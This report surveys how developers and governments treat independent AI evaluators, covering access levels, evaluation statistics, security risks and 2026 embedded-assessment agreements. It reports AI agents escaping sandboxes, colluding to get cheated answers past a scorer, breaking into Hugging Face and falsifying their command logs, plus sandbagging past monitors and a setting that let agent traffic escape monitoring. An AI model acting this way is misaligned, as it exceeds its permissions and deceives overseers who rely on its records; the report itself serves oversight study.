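# How governments and AI developers treat independent evaluators and critics

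## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and why they need permission

An independent AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system, or the developer's safety practices, and forms its own conclusions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Critics are a looser group of researchers, campaigners, journalists and former employees who publicly dispute what a developer or a government does about AI, with or without inside knowledge.

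The case for outside evaluators is that a developer must judge whether its own model is too risky to release while competing on speed and market share. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns.

An outsider can correct for that only by examining the system. But outsiders can't buy an unreleased model, its training code, or the logs of what it did inside the company, the way a consumer group can buy a toaster and take it apart. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Anyone who wants more access has to ask the developer or find a government willing to require it.

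### Who does the testing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, classifies testing by who does it. First-party testing is done by the developer, second-party testing by contractors the developer hires, and third-party testing by outsiders, ideally with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. According to the report, the advantages of third-party testing are independence, a wider range of backgrounds, and scale, since thousands of people are willing to do it.

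A strict reading of that ideal rules out almost everyone with good access, because an evaluator who sees a model before release has usually signed a contract to do so. Payment makes it even harder to say who counts as independent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to CNBC (2026), and Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. This looks much like second-party testing, though Anthropic lists Accenture among its independent evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, includes in third-party assessment the work of outside experts who add capacity to a developer's own team during a busy period. *Strengthening safety with external testing*, from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, defines independent lab work as outside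 teams applying their own methods, which a hired contractor could do.

With that caution, the main participants are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. It measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and reviews developers' risk assessments. It is a third party that takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products.
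- Apollo Research, also a third party, tests for deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, in areas such as manipulation and child safety, and builds open tools for doing so. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it declines payment from the company, which places it with the third parties.
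- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. It is a third party too, but under its current arrangement with Anthropic it needs the company's approval to publish.
- Government institutes are third parties with a state behind them. The best known are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Both test by agreement with developers.
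- Academics often work on products that anyone can use. At a joint workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton, experts called for legal protection for third-party evaluation, as Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported.
- Uninvited critics have no contract and usually no special access. Some test products, while others dispute what developers and evaluators publish. They can have stakes of their own: the magazine Mother Jones criticises OpenAI's evaluation programme, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

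### What evaluators produce

A capability test measures what a system can do. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or planning a laboratory procedure, then scores the attempts and reports the results. If the model gets far enough, the developer may train it to refuse such requests from the general public. It matters which version the evaluator tested, because results from an early version may not hold for the finished product. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints (snapshots from development) and the final launch candidates.

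Behavioural tests measure what a system tends to do when it has a choice. In July 2026, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. But a model may notice the test and behave well until it ends. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise from a test setting, but that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to serve a very long-term goal.

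Reviews of safety practices focus on the company rather than the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers supplied their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public version. Such reviews are still rare. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors focused on models and paid comparatively little attention to governance or safety culture.

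After OpenAI's models escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and an outside researcher to investigate. They began with two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. This was a weak basis for a full reconstruction of the incident, but it still produced an account from someone other than OpenAI.

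### Three routes to the evidence

Outsiders get evidence by consent, by legal compulsion, or by testing the public product without asking.

When access depends on the developer's consent, the developer signs an agreement that sets what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish. The developer can close this route on its own, either by refusing access or by offering less of it. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got four. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator on this route mostly risks losing access to the next model. METR has acknowledged that its work with non-public models, together with free computing, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

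The law can force developers to disclose information about their systems. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must document external evaluations and report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is involved, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, which can include internal files that no evaluator has seen.

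Legislators, officials and judges can close this route, as Newsom did in 2024 by vetoing SB 1047, a bill that would have forced some disclosure of safety practices. Private evaluators cannot open it themselves. In September 2026, NPR found no legal mandate for third-party evaluation. Evaluators who work for a regulator may have to give up control over what they ask and what they publish, and developers may be less welcoming to them afterwards.

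The third route needs no agreement, because anyone can open an account and probe a chatbot, or download a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). But terms of service often prohibit safety research, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so the tester risks a ban or legal action for work that the public might want done, though the developer can't easily take back downloaded weights. Testing a public product also doesn't show how a developer uses AI internally. Nobody testing ChatGPT from home would have learned what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company in July 2026.

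### Why the developer holds most of the leverage

Of the three routes, consent gives evaluators their closest view of models before release but their weakest bargaining position. The main reason they don't hold out for better terms is that the developer has the only copy of the evidence and picks who sees it. If one evaluator declines, another may accept. Outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks the companies can "almost dictate terms".

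Outside evaluators have some leverage, because a developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims needs somebody credible to check them. That need became pressing after the incidents of summer 2026. By then METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reported, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, so it could afford to turn down a developer's money. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

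Developers also have good reasons for caution. The details that bear on a model's risks are often ones a competitor would want, and some could help an attacker. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want evaluators to have much deeper access than they do now, accept that many of these details should stay confidential.

### Governments in four roles

A government might look like the natural counterweight, but it comes to the matter with several interests of its own.

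A government can test AI models itself. UK AISI gives priority to misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, and systems that act autonomously. The British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A government can also pass laws that require developers to disclose information or set rules for evaluators, as California did in September 2026 with two laws on independent verification bodies and AI auditors. It also buys AI systems and needs to know whether they work. Governments face criticism too. When President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", critics compared the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

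One government can hold all four roles at once, and they conflict. An agency that relies on a model has reason to find out about its problems early but also to keep them quiet. A government institute that tests by agreement needs the developer's goodwill, much as METR does, and also answers to politicians who may be counting on the industry for economic growth.

### Access, independence and trust

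People who argue about outside evaluation often confuse access, independence and trust. Access is what an evaluator may see, independence depends on who can influence the evaluator's conclusions, and trust is whether other people believe those conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises the full list, which also includes sufficient access and freedom to publish. Trust is not on the list, which is reasonable because a developer cannot grant it.

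In a hypothetical case, five engineers from a nonprofit called Harrow spend three months inside an AI company. They read whatever they ask for and interview whomever they like. They take no money, and the company has no say over their report. They conclude that the company's monitoring of its AI agents works. Harrow leaves its best evidence, a set of logs, out of the report because attackers could use the logs to learn how to evade the monitoring. Two of the five engineers also used to work at the company. A senator's staff read the report and assume it is a whitewash. Harrow has access and independence, but the staff still don't trust it, and another month inside the company would not change that.

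For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had deep access and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. In November 2026, Anthropic used its contractual right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions. The report was still informative to readers who already trusted METR, but it gave sceptics conclusions without much of the supporting evidence.

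### Timeline

- July 2023: Leading developers give the Biden administration voluntary commitments on AI safety, which include outside testing.
- March 2024: More than 350 researchers and advocates sign an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning protection from bans and lawsuits for good-faith testing.
- November 2024: Nine countries and the European Union form a network of AI safety institutes, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) records.
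- June 2025: The US government renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- July and August 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and outside investigators publish their findings.
- 29 September 2026: Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that six METR employees have access close to that of its own staff.
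- 16 November 2026: In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announces pilots in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire will work with its internal systems.

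## How much access an evaluator needs, and what a developer risks by giving it

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Evaluators can answer some questions about a model with that access, but there are others that even a skilled tester can't answer.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) presents the version of the argument for deeper access that later work builds on. Most of its terms come from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access opens them completely. The paper adds the term "outside-the-box" access for information about the system, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in January 2024, developers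 had given outside auditors little more than black-box access. The paper concludes that interpreting an audit requires knowing what access the auditor had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. But black-box queries are easy to repeat, work the same way on any model, show how the system would behave in practice, and carry less risk than stronger access.

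By 2026 the debate had moved on to how much more access evaluators need. In January Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, proposed three levels of access. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argued for letting evaluators work inside developers. Casper co-wrote all three papers, and staff of evaluation organisations helped write two, so they are better read as one developing argument than as three independent ones.

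### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with an ordinary account can find out what an ordinary user can get the product to do, including whether known tricks for bypassing its safeguards still work. But if the product refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to decline, or had the request blocked by a separate filter. Query limits may also keep the evaluator from collecting enough results to draw statistically meaningful conclusions. And an ordinary account gives access to a model only after the developer has decided to release it.

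A developer can remove the ambiguity by giving the evaluator access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and by switching off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. The evaluator can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Running the same tests with the safeguards on shows how much protection they add. The evaluator will still miss any behaviour that its prompts don't elicit. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

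Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read the raw version can better tell whether a model tried and failed or deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues report in their September paper that METR found access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate of monitoring systems from 52% to 80%. But written reasoning may become less reliable. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could sandbag on tests in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch it.

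Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on examples it chooses. This can bring out dangerous abilities that prompting alone does not, and it matters most for models that customers can fine-tune too. The developer can also share log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. An evaluator can use these to estimate how probable a response is without waiting for it to appear. Neither kind of access lets the evaluator see what inside the model produces the behaviour.

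Some tests require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how small changes would alter the output, which lets evaluators search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. Activations are the signals that pass through the network as it works, and evaluators can look in them for signs of deception or sandbagging, whatever the model writes. On models with published weights, researchers have used these methods to find harmful behaviours that testing by prompts had missed. In January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so its value there had to be inferred from work on open ones. Even with the complete weights, evaluators can't tell what the company lets the model do or who reads the alerts when something goes wrong.

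To answer those questions, an evaluator needs access to documents, staff and live systems. Documents let an evaluator check a developer's claims against its records, but the records can be misleading. For example, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's reasoning, were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff can explain how things work in practice and where they see gaps, though some may censor themselves around evaluators.

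Testing a live system can reveal faults that are missing from its documentation because nobody knows about them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting could remove that label from an agent's traffic, which would then escape monitoring. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

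Working on site does not guarantee full access, either. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found that agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their own commands.

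### Three levels and the word "appropriate"

The EU Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define "appropriate" in practical terms. Under the Code, appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to these standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
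|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: early versions, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Minimal: system prompt, model specification, topics left out of the training data, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | Substantial: adds the developer's testing methods and details of how the model connects to tools | At least 20 business days | The state of the art |
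| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves | Comprehensive: adds the make-up of the datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a significant jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model with a step-change in capability, or one whose release depends on the evaluation's results.

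External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, less time than even AL1, the lowest level, requires. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 today. But they matched the levels to standards using their own interpretation, which they expect to change, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

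Researchers also draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but places raw reasoning in AL2. A developer that announces "grey-box access" therefore tells the public very little unless it also lists what the evaluator could do.

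More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has the whole training dataset but can only query the model will still struggle to find a backdoor. An evaluator with deep access but only a week to use it may not get far, because deeper methods take longer to set up. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, though, because they give a more precise estimate from fewer runs.

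### How a clean result can mislead

Suppose that in about one of every thousand tasks, an AI agent deletes a log to hide a mistake. If the behaviour has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)^n.

SecureBio had four days with Astra. Suppose an evaluator can complete 125 runs a day and the behaviour appears in one run in 1,000 on average. In four days the evaluator can complete 500 runs, and the chance of missing the behaviour is 0.999^500, or about 61%. With 20 days and 2,500 runs, the chance falls to about 8%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 runs.

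The evaluator in the four-day test will probably report, truthfully, that it saw no deleted logs in 500 runs. That result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 170, though a reader could easily take it as strong evidence of safety. If the company then gives the agent 100,000 tasks a day, the agent will delete about 100 logs a day.

The calculation also overstates the evaluator's chance of seeing the behaviour, because real runs are often not independent. Suppose the agent always deletes the log on one kind of task out of a thousand, and never on the others. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who picks 30 of those kinds at random and runs each one 100 times also has 3,000 runs, but has a 97% chance of missing the behaviour, because repeated runs of the same kind of task add little new information.

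The evaluator may also fail to draw out what the model can do, for example because the test lacks the right tools or uses poor prompts. This is known as weak elicitation. If it makes the behaviour ten times rarer in the test than in real use, 3,000 runs will miss the behaviour about 74% of the time. Short deadlines make weak elicitation more likely, because evaluators have to rely on existing tests instead of building ones that suit the model.

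If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating that test will not reveal misbehaviour. During one stretch of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%, according to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues. The paper also cites Apollo Research's warning that a model can show signs of scheming midway through training and then learn to hide them, so that the finished version shows none.

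Deeper access helps here in ways that more queries can't, because an evaluator can test earlier versions of the model, look inside it for signs of sandbagging, or read logs of real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Developers can also benefit, since evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overstate a danger and so delay the release of a safe model.

### What the developer stands to lose

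Even limited access can expose a developer's trade secrets. An outsider may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. Documents about training data and methods could help a competitor build something similar. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, even under a confidentiality agreement, because they will still remember how a rival solved a problem.

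Theft of the weights would be worse, since whoever has them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection. It is the best example in their report of what developers fear, because most of the others, such as the stolen login tokens of a customer-service chatbot, don't involve evaluators.

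Evaluators also produce material that would be useful to an attacker, since a good test of a model's safeguards ends with a list of ways around them. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, though Charnock and colleagues treat this as an extreme case.

Developers also have to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts and devices, supervise them and answer their questions, and the engineers who do this may be busy with a release. A 20-day evaluation can delay that release, or produce results for a version the company never ships. Testing live monitoring systems can set off false alarms. Large investigations also cost money. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits.

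Legal exposure is the hardest of these concerns to answer. Once a developer shares incident reports or board minutes, a court may order their disclosure. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues point out that as long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing it. They suggest agreeing on procedures for handling disclosure orders and redacting sensitive details, but accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would be worthless.

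### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Developers often cite security in general terms when they limit access. Hurel and colleagues try to identify which kinds of access create which risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, engineers, security specialists and policy experts, including people from frontier developers. They consulted 39 experts in all, some of whom reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, but the report doesn't necessarily represent its views. The report covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators and law enforcement.

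The resulting matrix sets kinds of access against kinds of harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Access to | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
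|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries may be able to copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Letting an evaluator change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while queries and evaluation results carry the least. The "high" rating for queries is less worrying than it looks, at least once a model is on sale, because any customer can look for ways round its safeguards.

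The report proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections for each risk. To prevent theft, developers could log each session, screen the evaluators' staff and keep the weights in secure enclaves (sealed computing environments) from which nobody can export them. To guard against stolen credentials, it recommends hardware security keys and giving people only the access they need. Accounts should expire automatically when the evaluation ends. Contracts could require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. The developer is responsible for the technical measures, and most of the others are a joint responsibility.

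Many of these precautions are standard in cybersecurity, which is a good reason to think they would work. The ratings are less certain. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and want data from real evaluations to refine them. The matrix shows how an attacker could exploit an evaluator's access, but not how often that happens, and it omits the risks of having nobody outside the company examine the model. A developer can reasonably use it to choose precautions, but it is much weaker support for refusing access.

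### When deeper access is safer

The risk to a developer depends on how an evaluator gets access as well as how much they get. Remote testing often means sending login credentials over the internet, where a weakness in the evaluator's own network can expose them. An evaluator in the developer's office can use the company's laptop in a supervised room and leave with only approved notes. Charnock and colleagues argued in September that developers can therefore give deeper access on site under stronger controls. There is a precedent in patent cases, where lawyers and experts may inspect a rival's source code on that company's secured computers, with every visit logged, but may not take copies away.

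Working on site can make the weights safer, but it puts trade secrets at greater risk. Visitors overhear conversations and see screens, and staff may tell them more over lunch than they would in writing. Developers can keep evaluators away from unrelated work and require them by contract to wait before joining a competitor. Some US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

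A developer can also offer what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, because they stay on the developer's machines. This would allow most white-box methods while blocking the simplest form of theft, though the results might still reveal details of the design. A developer that worries more about exposing its documents than its model could offer this access and share less about how it trained the model.

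The protections for the most sensitive access are the least proven. Secure enclaves need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models. As of their September paper, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the controls meant to contain a developer's own AI agents.

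## The terms developers set for evaluators

Until 2026, most access agreements between developers and evaluators were for remote testing. Developers have since begun to sign agreements for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that the two sides need to settle before an embedded assessment begins:

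- Which systems and practices can the evaluators examine?
- Can they gather information from infrastructure, staff and documents, or only from some of these?
- How long does the assessment last?
- When does it happen, and who decides that?
- What are the terms on access rights, security, independence and legal protection?
- How much do the evaluators publish?
- Whom can they go to with a serious concern?

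The list leaves out who chooses the evaluator. So far the developer has always done that.

### The first assessments on site

METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call this work an audit, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations. By October 2025 METR had better terms. To review Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, and obtained additional non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

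In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in what Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. During that assessment and a later pilot at OpenAI, the outside evaluators found several previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' monitoring.

The next assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, each in its own sandbox (a sealed test environment). About 1,200 of them started using an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept cheated answers, and in the process broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

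METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the outside investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days on site over three visits and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day.

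OpenAI had a lot of control over the investigation. It defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July, although the version on Redwood Research's website gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators couldn't use the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

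On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the investigators had a fixed list of seven questions that left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Another thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR next time. The second reader still praised the investigators' work, and others were glad to have more than the company's own account.

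METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). They also said they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. No contract clause required them to consider this, and a better contract would not have removed the worry as long as developers were free to invite nobody.

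METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A separate pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.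 OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

That last restriction is the worst in these early assessments, because readers of the summary could not tell whether anything was missing and so could not know whether to trust the rest of it less. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September promises and the October negotiations

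On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the risks of AI that helps to build its own successors. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him with "employee-like access". Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

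In private, both companies asked for more and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, however, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, while new ones would need its approval until they had built a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

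OpenAI's answer doesn't rule out considerable control over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent, and reported that AI companies already use such language in certain contracts. A company with that clause can limit the evidence published for each conclusion by treating some of it as confidential, without approving the full text or changing any conclusion.

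Evaluators also had demands. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. In September, evaluators also set out minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to AI companies, and be protected from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessments disclose redactions and limits on access.

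### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, along with plans for three tiers of evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. For METR and Transluce, the last column of the table gives the general practice that OpenAI described to Reuters in October.

| Arrangement | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
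| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations; SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier |
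| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months; four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer; selected models, data, code and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence; what staff say needs attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in principle | OpenAI redacts confidential information; evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions |
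| OpenAI and Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss, and how to improve them | The same general practice |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

The details of Anthropic's tiers come from Reuters. Most of the details about OpenAI come from the company's announcement and from Apollo. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

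Goodfire's work looks much more like a contractor's than an independent evaluator's, and Mowshowitz thinks so too. He mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The arrangement may help OpenAI a lot, but the public shouldn't expect much scrutiny from it.

### Who chooses the evaluator and the subject

Other industries also give the inspected party some say over who inspects it. States must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency designates for nuclear safeguards, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a state that can object to an inspector has much less power than a company that picks its own. An AI developer can avoid an evaluator it expects to be difficult without refusing anyone, and outsiders would not know.

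OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed testing each other's models under a legally binding agreement. A competitor would have a strong incentive to look for faults. But according to Mint, the proposal covers only commercially available models, which each company would query through an API (the interface software uses to reach a model). Neither company would learn much about what the other does internally.

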